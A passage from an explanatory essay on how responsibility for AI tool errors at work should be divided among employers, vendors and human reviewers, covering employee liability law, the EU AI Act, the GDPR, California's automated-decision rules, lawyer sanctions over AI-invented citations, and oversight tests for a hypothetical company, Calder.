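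If the agency theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue vendors as well as employers. This would give vendors a financial reason to find problems like the career-break bias before their customers do, whatever their terms of use say about checking outputs.

### Whether the employer can pass the cost on

Once Calder has paid, English law allows it in principle to recover the money from the employee who made the mistake. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company, and injured him. The company's insurer paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords ruled for the company by three to two. The ruling was unpopular enough that British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully.

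German labour courts have gone much further in protecting employees. When an employee causes a loss through her work, the share she must bear depends on how badly she was at fault:

| Degree of fault | What the employee pays |
|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing |
| Ordinary negligence | A share that the court decides |
| Gross negligence | Usually everything, but the court can reduce it |
| Intent | Everything |

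When an employee causes a loss through ordinary negligence, a court divides it between her and her employer by considering how error-prone the work is, how large the loss is, whether the employer could have insured against it, and what she earns. The employer must prove that she was at fault. If an outsider sues her, she can require the employer to cover its share.

The courts set these limits because the employer organises the work. It chooses the equipment, staffing and pace, and so creates many of the risks that turn a small lapse into a large loss. At first the courts protected only people in dangerous jobs, such as drivers. In 1994 the Federal Labour Court extended the protection to all work an employee does for the business, which includes checking invoices.

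Suppose Calder's accountants worked in Germany and one of them approved the $30,000 duplicate bill. If she overlooked it on her 240th invoice of the day, a court might call that slight negligence and leave Calder with the whole loss. If the court found ordinary negligence, the number of invoices Calder gave her would count in her favour. If she had approved the bill without opening it, she could be grossly negligent and owe far more.

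Even a grossly negligent employee doesn't always have to pay for all the damage. In 2010 Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who heard an alarm from an MRI scanner, tried to turn it off and pressed the button that shuts down the magnet, causing tens of thousands of euros in damage. The court found her grossly negligent but limited what she owed to a year's wages from that job, €3,840.

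French employers can generally recover a loss from an employee only if she meant to harm them, and Dutch employers only if she acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness. California requires employers to reimburse losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. These rules support the idea that whoever arranges the work should bear most of the financial loss when it goes wrong. But because they only cover money, they would not stop Calder from giving the accountant a written warning.

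### The EU's rules for providers and deployers

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act sets human oversight duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It divides them between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Calder's ranking tool would be high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a system that people can effectively oversee. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The deployer's main duty, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority,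 as well as the necessary support". Applied to Calder, the two articles divide the HR officer's needs roughly like this:

| What the HR officer needs | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|
| A screen that lets her make sense of a rank | Vendor |
| Information about where the tool goes wrong | Vendor |
| A way to override a rejection or stop the tool | Vendor |
| Training, and the skills for the task | Calder |
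| The right to overrule the tool | Calder |
| Support, which should include enough time | Calder |

These duties fall on organisations. The HR officer isn't a deployer, because she uses the tool under Calder's authority, so a regulator that found the oversight inadequate would pursue Calder or the vendor. The maximum fine for breaching either set of duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

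As a deployer, Calder would also have to tell applicants that it was using the tool, and tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them. It would have to monitor how the tool worked. If it had reason to think the tool posed a risk to people's fundamental rights, it would have to inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend the tool's use. The data scientist's warning in April might have been such a reason. Under the Act, the head of recruitment could not have set the warning aside just because three vacancies were overdue.

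Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that the two articles need to be read together because oversight fails if either side neglects its part. Some scholars and practitioners think Article 14 concerns only developers. Constantino accepts that it is too early to know how the articles will work in practice. Calder shows why the combined reading makes sense. The HR officer can't interpret a rank that appears without reasons, however much training she gets, and a well-designed screen doesn't help her if she has no time to read it.

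The wording leaves organisations a lot of freedom. Providers need to enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and deployers may organise their own resources as they see fit. Neither article states how many cases a person can check in an hour. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart when asked for evidence of oversight. Such a chart would not show that Calder's HR officer can do the job.

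The Act also gives Calder's accountants much less than it gives the HR officer, because a tool that codes invoices is not normally high-risk. The accountants are covered by a duty on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. This duty has applied since February 2025. Companies originally had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires them only to support its development and says they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

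The same regulation delayed the oversight duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The stand-alone group includes employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Calder's ranking tool could therefore remain exempt for years. A later update like the one to the parser might make the duties apply, but the parties could easily disagree about whether the change was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

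### When a person's involvement counts

Data protection law affects what reviewers do. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented. It must then usually let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

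A company can avoid these restrictions by involving a person, so it has a reason to employ a reviewer even if the reviewer improves nothing. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied a similar test to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their role had been more than symbolic.

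In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The rules on automated decisions can therefore apply even when a loan officer passes on a refusal that follows from the score.

Nobody looked at the planner's application before she got the rejection email, so under the GDPR the decision about her was almost certainly automated. Calder's weekly sample would not have changed that, even though Calder could truthfully tell its board that it had a human in the loop.

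California's privacy regulator sets a more precise test in its regulations on automated decisions, which employers must follow from January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement exempts a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Calder's HR officer would probably fail the first condition, since nobody has taught her what a rank means.

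California's newest law protects employees when their employer uses AI to judge them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, calling its restrictions overly broad and noting that forthcoming privacy regulations would partly cover the same ground (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The vetoed bill covered hiring, but according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the new requirements apply only to discipline and dismissal, so the law would not help the planner.

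From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, samples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The employer must pay a $500 penalty for each violation.

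Under SB 947, an employer can't use an AI system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the flag can't be grounds for dismissal. At Calder, by contrast, a rejection stands unless the HR officer finds a reason to reverse it. If she had to confirm each rejection before it went out, no applicant would be rejected while she was still unsure.

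The law could also protect reviewers. If Calder were in California and used software to score its accountants on how many errors they missed, it could not discipline an accountant because of a low score alone. Someone would also have to look at the invoices she had handled.

But the statute does not define "primarily relies", and lawyers expect disputes about it. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several may claim that it needs no corroboration. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

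### A duty nobody could perform

Rules that require human oversight could leave reviewers worse off if courts then treat every missed error as a breach of duty. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that this is a real danger, because when a regulator requires a task that people cannot reliably perform, merely operating the system becomes a kind of breach.

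Htin's argument uses the Learned Hand formula, which an American judge proposed in 1947 as a test of negligence. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Htin considers an AI tool that finds tumours through patterns in an image that no doctor can see. Asking the doctor to verify each finding by eye asks for something beyond human senses. The burden is then effectively infinite, and the doctor isn't negligent for failing to do it.

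The formula can also show who failed to take a precaution. In the earlier example, an accountant with 96 seconds per invoice missed an average of 1.8 wrong invoices a day. If that average fell to about 0.7 with three minutes per invoice, and an uncorrected error costs $1,000 on average, the extra checking would prevent about $1,100 in losses a day. It would take seven more hours a day, which would cost Calder about $350 in wages at $50 an hour. Calder could easily afford that, but the accountant could do the extra checking only by working those hours without pay.

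One objection is that courts applying negligence usually ask what a reasonable person would have done and make little allowance for individual weakness. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one, although she could not yet have met it. A court could similarly hold a new reviewer to the standard of a skilled one. But the learner could have become a skilled driver, whereas Htin is concerned with tasks at which practice does not help enough, such as watching a nearly perfect system for hours and reacting at the right moment.

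Htin also claims that courts tend to infer carelessness from the accident itself, because nobody can reconstruct why a complex model failed, but he offers no survey of judgments to support this. He proposes that courts should instead presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised standard. He also proposes that they should find deployers negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do.

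### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts in several countries have punished lawyers personally for filing documents that cited cases an AI tool had made up, even though the lawyers didn't build the tool and many said they hadn't known it could invent cases. These rulings seem to contradict the idea that reviewers should be spared blame for an AI system's errors.

A lawyer can easily catch this error, because she can look up each case in a legal database and has the training to read it. She can also refuse to sign. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Blaming her is consistent with excusing an HR officer who sees only ranks, because the lawyer could have known of the fault and prevented it with modest effort.

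It is less obvious how to divide responsibility among the lawyer who used the tool, the colleagues who signed the document or supervised the work, and the firm. American courts have given at least three different answers:

| Case | Lawyer who used AI | Colleagues who did not check | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty | The lawyer who signed was jointly liable | Jointly liable |
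| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | No penalty | No penalty | Two firms had to pay about $31,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar | The same for two colleagues | No penalty |

Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and the New York judge applied it to the firm in *Mata*. In *Lacey*, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without knowing they came from AI. The official who decided the penalty thought the lawyers had admitted their mistakes sincerely and made only the firms pay.

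*Johnson v. Dunn* comes closest to dividing responsibility between an organisation and its reviewers. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft. Neither that colleague nor the head of their practice group, whose name was on the document, checked them. The judge sanctioned all three but not the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this, including a policy on AI use that the partner had ignored.

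The judge considered what the firm had done beforehand as well as whose name was on the filing, which seems right. But firms could wrongly conclude from her decision that a written policy is enough. A policy is good evidence of care if lawyers have the time and tools to follow it. If a firm writes "check every citation" in a handbook and then sets deadlines that make checking impossible, the policy mainly protects the firm.

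Professional rules are meant to prevent this by giving managers duties of their own. The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that managing lawyers should set clear policies on generative AI, and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure their staff follow the profession's rules. Under the association's model rules, a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's instructions is still responsible for a clear violation, but is protected if the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question.

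An English court took a similar view in June 2025, in *Ayinde v. Haringey*. It referred a trainee barrister to her regulator for putting fictitious cases into a legal argument, but also raised questions about those who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. It warned that guidance on AI was not enough by itself, and that in future cases it would ask whether the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical measures to ensure that lawyers complied with it.

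In the same week as SB 947, Newsom signed a law that bans lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another new law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Both laws keep a qualified person in charge, but how fair this is to that person depends on whether their employer lets them use their judgment.

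### Auditors and accountants

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors and others outside the company. International auditing standards make the partner who leads an audit responsible for its overall quality, even when the audit team uses software. The audit firm has a separate duty to provide suitable technology and manage quality across all its work. A partner can therefore be at fault for accepting an AI tool's conclusion without enough evidence, and the firm can be at fault for giving its staff an unsuitable tool.

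The standards describe automation bias as an obstacle to the scepticism that auditors are supposed to show. An auditor has a harder task than a lawyer with a list of citations. If a tool reads a million transactions and flags 40 as unusual, she can examine the 40, but she can't read the rest to see what the tool missed. She has to rely on tests of the tool, which usually only her firm or the vendor can run. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the six largest firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

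Some of Calder's accountants may belong to a professional body, although they are not auditors. Many of these bodies follow the international ethics code for accountants, which also covers members who work inside companies. Since December 2024, the code has required accountants who intend to use a technology's output to consider whether that output is suitable for the purpose. Relevant factors include whether they understand the output and whether anyone has tested the technology properly.

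A qualified accountant at Calder may therefore have a personal duty that the HR officer lacks. This duty gives her a good reason to ask the financial controller for the tool's error rates, and to object in writing if the controller won't provide them. It could also leave her worse off, because if she keeps approving invoices without them, her professional body might criticise her for relying on a tool she couldn't assess, while Calder criticises her for working too slowly.

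### When the firm bears the cost in public

Large consultancies have made mistakes much like the lawyers' without any individual publicly taking the blame. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly 440,000 Australian dollars that the Australian government had paid for a report on the welfare system. An academic had noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool.

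In May 2026, EY's Canadian firm withdrew a study of fraud in loyalty schemes. Hobson (2026), in *The human in the loop*, summarises the Financial Times's report of the episode. Researchers at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found that more than half of the study's footnotes were fabricated, broken or misattributed. The study also gave $200 billion as both the size of the loyalty market and the value of unclaimed points. EY replied that it took accuracy seriously and was committed to using AI responsibly.

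Anyone who clicked on the footnotes would have found these errors, so a reviewer with an afternoon to check them would have little excuse for missing them. But the reports carried the firms' names, and the firms took the public blame. Deloitte owed its client work of a certain quality, whoever at Deloitte had written it. A court filing, by contrast, has a lawyer's signature on it, so the judge can question an individual. Neither firm's public response shows what happened to the staff involved, so someone may still have been blamed internally.

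Hobson argues that oversight requires time to read, the authority to delay publication and a culture that values rigour over speed. He points out that EY had publicised 30% growth in its AI-related revenue and the 15,000 staff who had worked on AI projects for clients. These figures show what the firm chose to measure, though not that anyone at EY Canada felt pressed to skip the checks. An internal investigation should consider that choice before it turns to whoever approved the study.

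### Disciplining staff for AI errors

Many employees expect to be blamed for AI errors. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) describes a survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of HR by IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on using them. Of the employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the HR heads believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding it. The 43% figure is based on what employees feel, not on how often employers discipline anyone.

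In the same article, Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer at the Canadian firm Borden Ladner Gervais, warns that being blamed is not the same as being unfairly disciplined. She advises employers to treat AI like any other work tool. An employee can expect discipline for causing serious damage by sending a client an AI system's answer without reading it, or for knowingly putting confidential information into a tool against company rules. The situation is different if the employee was trained, followed the policy, used her judgement and double-checked the information, but a mistake still got through.

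Lapointe's distinction fits the earlier argument about fairness because it depends on the employee's conduct, not on how bad the result was. She also says that disciplining someone is harder if the company hasn't first approved the tools, trained its staff and written down what they must review. The employer should then investigate as it would for any other offence.

Comparing AI with other work tools has limits. An employee who crashes a company van could usually see the hazard, but a reviewer may follow every rule and still have no way to see that a rank is wrong. The instruction to "use your judgement" is too vague to tell her what else she should have done. An employer applying Lapointe's test should therefore ask what the employee could see on her screen, as well as whether she followed the policy.

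Under that test, Calder could discipline the accountant who approved ten invoices without opening them, if its policy required her to open them and she had time to. It would have no grounds to discipline the HR officer, who checked her sample as instructed and never saw the planner's application. It would have more reason to discipline the head of recruitment, who ignored a specific warning.

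## Ways to match responsibility to control

Disciplining the head of recruitment might be fair, but it would come too late to help the planner. Calder could do more for the next applicant by deciding in advance who answers for each part of the tool's work and giving those people the means to control it. Grote and colleagues call this aligning control with accountability. In their theory, control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

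Calder risked two mismatches between responsibility and control: an HR officer who had to answer for rankings she couldn't influence, and a head of recruitment who could change the cut-off but didn't expect anyone to question him about career breaks.

### Moving accountability as systems get harder to control

Grote and colleagues argue that different people should answer for a system's results as it becomes harder to understand and steer. They distinguish three levels:

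| Kind of system | Who can control its results | Who should answer for them |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed rules or a small trained model | Users, if the system is explainable and leaves them the final decision | Users |
| A large trained model that developers have frozen | Users in part at best; developers in part, by limiting its use | Developers |
| A deep neural network that keeps learning from new data | Developers in part, by testing and monitoring it | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers lack enough control |

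When users can no longer understand and correct a system, its developers also become accountable for its results. Developers can gain some control by freezing a model once it is accurate enough, because it then stays predictable. They can also set an operating envelope, which limits the cases a system may decide or the outputs it may give. For example, if a face recognition system learned only from well-lit photos, they can stop it from deciding on dark ones. Calder's vendor could have sent every CV with a career break to a person, unranked, until it had tested the new parser on such CVs.

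Having to answer for results may change what developers build. Grote and colleagues cite a study of teams that made software for Amazon's Alexa to hold engaging conversations with people. The teams mostly used scripted rules instead of large language models. This made it easier to keep the conversations socially acceptable.

When senior managers push developers to release a system that the developers can't test or monitor properly, Grote and colleagues would hold the senior managers accountable. This seems right, since the managers are the ones who can delay the release or pay for more testing.

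Calder's ranking tool belongs in the middle row, so the vendor's developers should answer for its results. But the head of recruitment chose the cut-off, and the three groups have no obvious place for a middle manager who controls the settings. Many language models are also hard to place. A frozen version used by a company belongs in the middle row, although even the model's developers can't fully explain its outputs. Calder would do better to ask who controls each decision than to copy the table.

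Nobody has yet tested the theory's six propositions. Grote and colleagues think it is especially worth testing whether systems get safer when developers are held accountable for how people use them.

### Renegotiating the division as a tool changes

The right division of responsibility for a tool can change within months, as the parser update showed. Grote and colleagues therefore want developers, users and managers to negotiate it repeatedly, first when the company defines the problem it wants the tool to solve and again as people learn how the tool behaves.

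If each side treats negotiations over responsibility as a contest, it will try to keep as much control and accept as little accountability as possible. Grote and colleagues hope people will look for trades that benefit everyone. For example, a vendor that explains its rankings gives up some secrecy, but its customers make fewer mistakes and have fewer reasons to sue.

They describe a company whose data scientists were building a hiring tool and wanted managers and employees to hand over their performance assessments. This caused tension, and the HR team had to mediate. It persuaded managers and employees that basing hiring decisions on data would improve them, and explained to the data scientists which data they could not have for legal and ethical reasons. It also set a new company-wide standard for evaluating performance. Probably no one could have written all this into a responsibility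 matrix at the start.

In another of their examples, researchers developing a Covid-19 contact-tracing tool with a public health agency had planned to use far more complex models that were slightly more accurate. After long consultation, they chose one that everyone involved could understand. A company can likewise choose a tool that the people responsible for its outputs can understand.

The consultancy Deloitte similarly criticises RACI charts because they show authority as fixed. It recommends adding rights to override the system and paths for escalating problems. Calder could also review its matrix after every vendor update, change to the cut-off and justified complaint.

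Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often negotiate better results at the expense of weaker ones. They hope that a shared norm of accountability will restrain the powerful. An HR officer negotiating with her own director and a software company might not want to rely on that norm. She would be in a stronger position with figures on which errors she can catch and how long catching them takes.

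### Who can prevent an error most cheaply

Several people often have some control over the same error. Calder's data scientist can make the invoice tool more accurate, and the accountant can check its work more slowly. For such cases, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

The accountant reviews 300 invoices a day, or 75,000 in a year of 250 working days. As before, the figures are invented. If 2% of the invoices are wrong, that makes 1,500, and if she catches 70% of those, 450 errors remain. Suppose the data scientist could halve the tool's errors with 400 hours of work a year. Alternatively, Calder could double the time for each invoice, which would take another 2,000 hours a year, or roughly one more full-time accountant. Assume that this raises the catch rate to 85%.

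| | Wrong invoices | Caught | Missed | Extra hours | Hours per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,500 | 70% | 450 | | |
| Halve the tool's errors | 750 | 70% | 225 | 400 | 1.8 |
| Double the review time | 1,500 | 85% | 225 | 2,000 | 8.9 |
| Do both | 750 | 85% | about 112 | 2,400 | 7.1 |

Both options prevent 225 errors, but improving the tool takes a fifth as many hours. It could also reduce errors in the invoices that the tool approves without an accountant seeing them.

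Extra review is cheaper if an hour of the data scientist's time costs more than five times an hour of the accountant's, or if changes to suppliers' invoice layouts force the data scientist to redo the work more than five times a year. The data scientist's work takes 400 hours however many invoices there are, but extra review takes less time when there are fewer of them. If both people cost the same per hour, review is therefore cheaper for any company with fewer than 15,000 invoices a year.

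Review can also take less time if the accountant knows which bills are likely to contain errors. If nearly all the errors were on bills from new suppliers, and those bills made up a tenth of the total, doubling her time on them alone would add only 200 hours.

The rule shows which change to make first, but it may still be worth making both. At the earlier figures of $50 an hour for the accountant and $1,000 for each uncorrected error, doubling the review time after the data scientist's fix would cost $100,000 a year and prevent about $112,500 in losses.

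The accountant can't assign the data scientist to the invoice tool or hire a second accountant. To deal with this problem, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in a 1972 article asking who can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the answer. At Calder that person is the financial controller. She has a reason to make the comparison if the cost of missed errors comes out of her budget.

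The rule is about who should bear a cost, and someone isn't to blame for an error just because they could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calder's data scientist has done nothing wrong if nobody asked for the 400 hours of work.

### What a reviewer needs before blame is fair

Some errors would still reach the accountant after the data scientist's fix. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

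Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call such arrangements "fictional human oversight". They want organisations to stop treating a reviewer's presence as proof of control and to test what the reviewer can do. Their perspective piece has no new data, so it can't show how common fictional oversight is, but most of the tests it suggests need few resources. The conditions below combine their list with that of Gaube and colleagues, with tests Calder might use to check each one.

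| What the reviewer needs | How Calder could test for it |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Plant errors, give her full records and no time limit, and see what she finds |
| Time | Plant similar errors at the normal pace and at half that pace |
| Evidence | Plant similar errors with and without the reasons for the tool's output |
| Power to change the result | Follow each override to see whether it survived |
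| A route to escalate | Record each concern, who answered it, how long that took and what changed |
| Protection from penalty | Compare the appraisals of people who override often with those of people who rarely do |

Planted errors can reveal problems with the job as well as careless accountants, if Calder changes one thing at a time. Suppose two experienced recruiters pick 80 rejected applications that both agree should have gone forward. The HR officer sees 40 of them with only a rank and reinstates 12. She sees the other 40 with the reasons for the rank and reinstates 26. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the rank-only screen probably left out information she needed. Calder should also include applications that deserved rejection, because reasons can persuade people to make bad decisions too.

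An override log needs to include what happened after each override. If the HR officer puts ten candidates back and the hiring managers, who can see which ones she restored, interview none of them, she has formal authority but no real influence over who gets interviewed. The log should also record overrides that made things worse, since Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm.

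The override rate alone can't show whether reviewers are checking carefully, though some advisers would rely on it. In ITPro, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suspects a rubber stamp if people approve 99% of what an AI system proposes. But a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% if the tool were wrong 1% of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn against confusing a good model with review that is only a formality. Planted errors can help Calder tell the two apart, because Calder knows how many errors the reviewers should have caught.

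Escalation records are easier to interpret. If the HR officer reported 12 concerns last year and nobody changed anything, either all 12 were mistaken or the escalation route doesn't work. An outsider could find out which by checking a few of the concerns. Protection is the hardest condition to test, because reviewers who fear a penalty may never override anything, which leaves no penalties to record. Calder could use an anonymous survey to ask reviewers whether they had ever let an output through to avoid an argument.

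A missing condition excuses a reviewer only for the errors it affects. An accountant who overlooks a wrong supplier name on a document in front of her can't blame the lack of an escalation route. Escalation and protection matter when she notices a problem but can't fix it herself or is afraid to.

### Whether every decision needs one name

Common advice is to make one person accountable for whatever an AI agent does. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published 29 AI experts' views on a statement that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% agreed. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that talking as if agents "decide" helps companies and governments escape responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University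 strongly disagreed with the statement. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo thought treating agents as autonomous might be fine when the stakes are low.

In their panel article, Elizabeth Renieris and three colleagues gave two pieces of advice that are hard to reconcile. The first was to "Name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. The second was to govern the whole system, including the developers who built it, the company that deploys it and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles argues that a company can name someone much more easily than it can govern all those people. The person named may then be an employee who approved a system they could neither inspect nor stop.

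The panel's vote leaves open which person to name. An expert could agree that an agent shouldn't count as the decision maker and still think the head of recruitment, rather than the HR officer, should answer for the rankings. An earlier vote didn't settle this either. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of the panel thought that holding agentic AI accountable required new management approaches, while a quarter disagreed, warning that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations accountable.

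Much of the trouble comes from requiring a named person for "every decision". Only the accountant handles all 75,000 invoices, so if Calder needs a name beside each, it will probably use hers. In ITPro, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suggests naming an owner for each important AI workflow instead. According to the article, that owner must also have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. At Calder, the owners would be the financial controller for invoices and the head of recruitment for rankings.

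Giving a system's owner the power to stop it resolves much of the tension, because the owner can then put pressure on everyone else. If the vendor won't say how often its tool fails, the owner can stop using it. But the head of recruitment already had the power to change the cut-off and didn't, because he wanted to fill three vacancies.

Calder could deal with this by deciding in advance when the tool must stop. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend tying such decisions to concrete failure thresholds. American regulators have long treated it as a warning sign of discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. Calder could apply the same threshold to applicants with career breaks. In the earlier example, 11% of them passed, compared with 16% of the others. The ratio is 69%, so Calder would suspend the tool even if the head of recruitment preferred to wait. The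 data scientist, who would see the figures first, should have the authority to suspend it.

A named owner must also be able to answer for a workflow without taking the blame for everything in it. If the vendor had hidden a known fault, the head of recruitment would have to explain why Calder chose that vendor and what Calder did after discovering the fault, but the vendor would be to blame for hiding it. This distinction makes the two pieces of advice compatible. Naming an owner lets people know whom to ask, and governing the whole system lets the owner get answers from the others and make them fix what is wrong.

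### Gaps, vendors and small firms

Dividing responsibility among so many people could leave nobody feeling responsible. In the Wharton survey, business leaders disagreed about who should answer for an AI agent's mistakes. When Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the survey, asked senior leaders about this, they most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. In the survey, 48% of managers said they let AI do work but required a person's approval before it took effect. Many companies may therefore be relying on approvers without having decided what the approvers are responsible for.

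Calder can reduce this risk by giving each duty to one person instead of several. It also needs a rule that makes the business owner responsible for problems nobody foresaw, because he can refuse to use the tool if he thinks the risk is too great, while the HR officer cannot.

Vendors may refuse to accept their share of responsibility. Their terms can also be hard to read, because one product may use several models, each with its own conditions. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Sarah Murphy, a company lawyer, advises setting a few non-negotiable terms at the start instead of trying to negotiate every clause. For the ranking tool, Calder might insist on a month's notice of updates, the right to keep the old version during that month, and a reason for each rank.

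If the vendor refuses, Calder can buy another tool or use this one for less. For example, it could use the ranks to decide which applications HR reads first and stop rejecting anyone automatically. It can't fairly make the HR officer take on the duties the vendor refused. The head of recruitment would be choosing to use the tool on those terms, so he should answer for it.

The problem is harder for a small firm with 3,000 invoices a year, which has no data scientist and whose one bookkeeper may also be its only reviewer. But the mismatch between control and accountability can be milder there, because the owner often buys the tool, uses it and pays for its mistakes. The firm can also limit what the tool does. ITPro suggests letting an agent settle differences within an agreed tolerance, sending unusual cases to a person, and putting changes to a supplier's bank details through a separate check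 that the agent doesn't control.

The case for making vendors responsible is also stronger when their customers are small. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers of this size, with the same error and catch rates as Calder, and spends 400 hours halving the tool's errors. Each customer then misses nine fewer errors a year, or 900 in total, which is less than half an hour of the vendor's work per error. No customer could spare the time to do this alone, and none is important enough to the vendor to demand it. A trade association or a regulator might have to ask on behalf of all of them.

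Reviewers may also check less carefully if they are responsible for less. This is a serious worry, since people can check more when they have to answer for their decisions. But under the division proposed here, the accountant still has to show how she checked, and Calder still plants errors in her pile. She no longer answers for errors she couldn't reasonably have caught. Even if her catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, the rate assumed earlier for a careless accountant, she would miss 450 of the 750 errors left after the data scientist's fix, the same number as before.

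Too much accountability can also make reviewers check more than they need to. Infobae's *¿Por qué incluso tus mejores empleados pasan por alto los sistemas* (2026), republished from Harvard Business Review, describes a global bank that approved an AI system for routine credit decisions in late 2022. In pilot tests, the system was faster than people and reduced errors. Six months later, most applications still went through human review because staff had added double checks, manual confirmations and exceptions, each easy to defend. The article attributes this to accountability structures that made it professionally dangerous to defer to the system.

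Some of those checks may have caught cases that the pilot tests didn't cover, so the bank would have needed to compare the overrides with the loans' outcomes. But a reviewer who expects blame for every error has reason to add a check even if it finds nothing. Grote and colleagues mention restaurant inspectors who kept using their own rules of thumb even though an AI system's recommendations were more accurate. Senior managers should therefore also discourage overrides that make results worse, without punishing people for disagreeing.

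### Calder's ranking tool, role by role

Calder's earlier responsibility matrix showed who did four tasks. A fuller version also needs to include the vendor and state what each person must have before they can fairly be held responsible for their part.

| Role | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Error rates, known weaknesses, the reasons on the reviewer's screen and notice of updates | Results from Calder that show how the tool behaves with Calder's settings |
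| Data scientist | Testing each update on recent applications and comparing pass rates every month | Old applications, enough hours and the right to suspend the tool |
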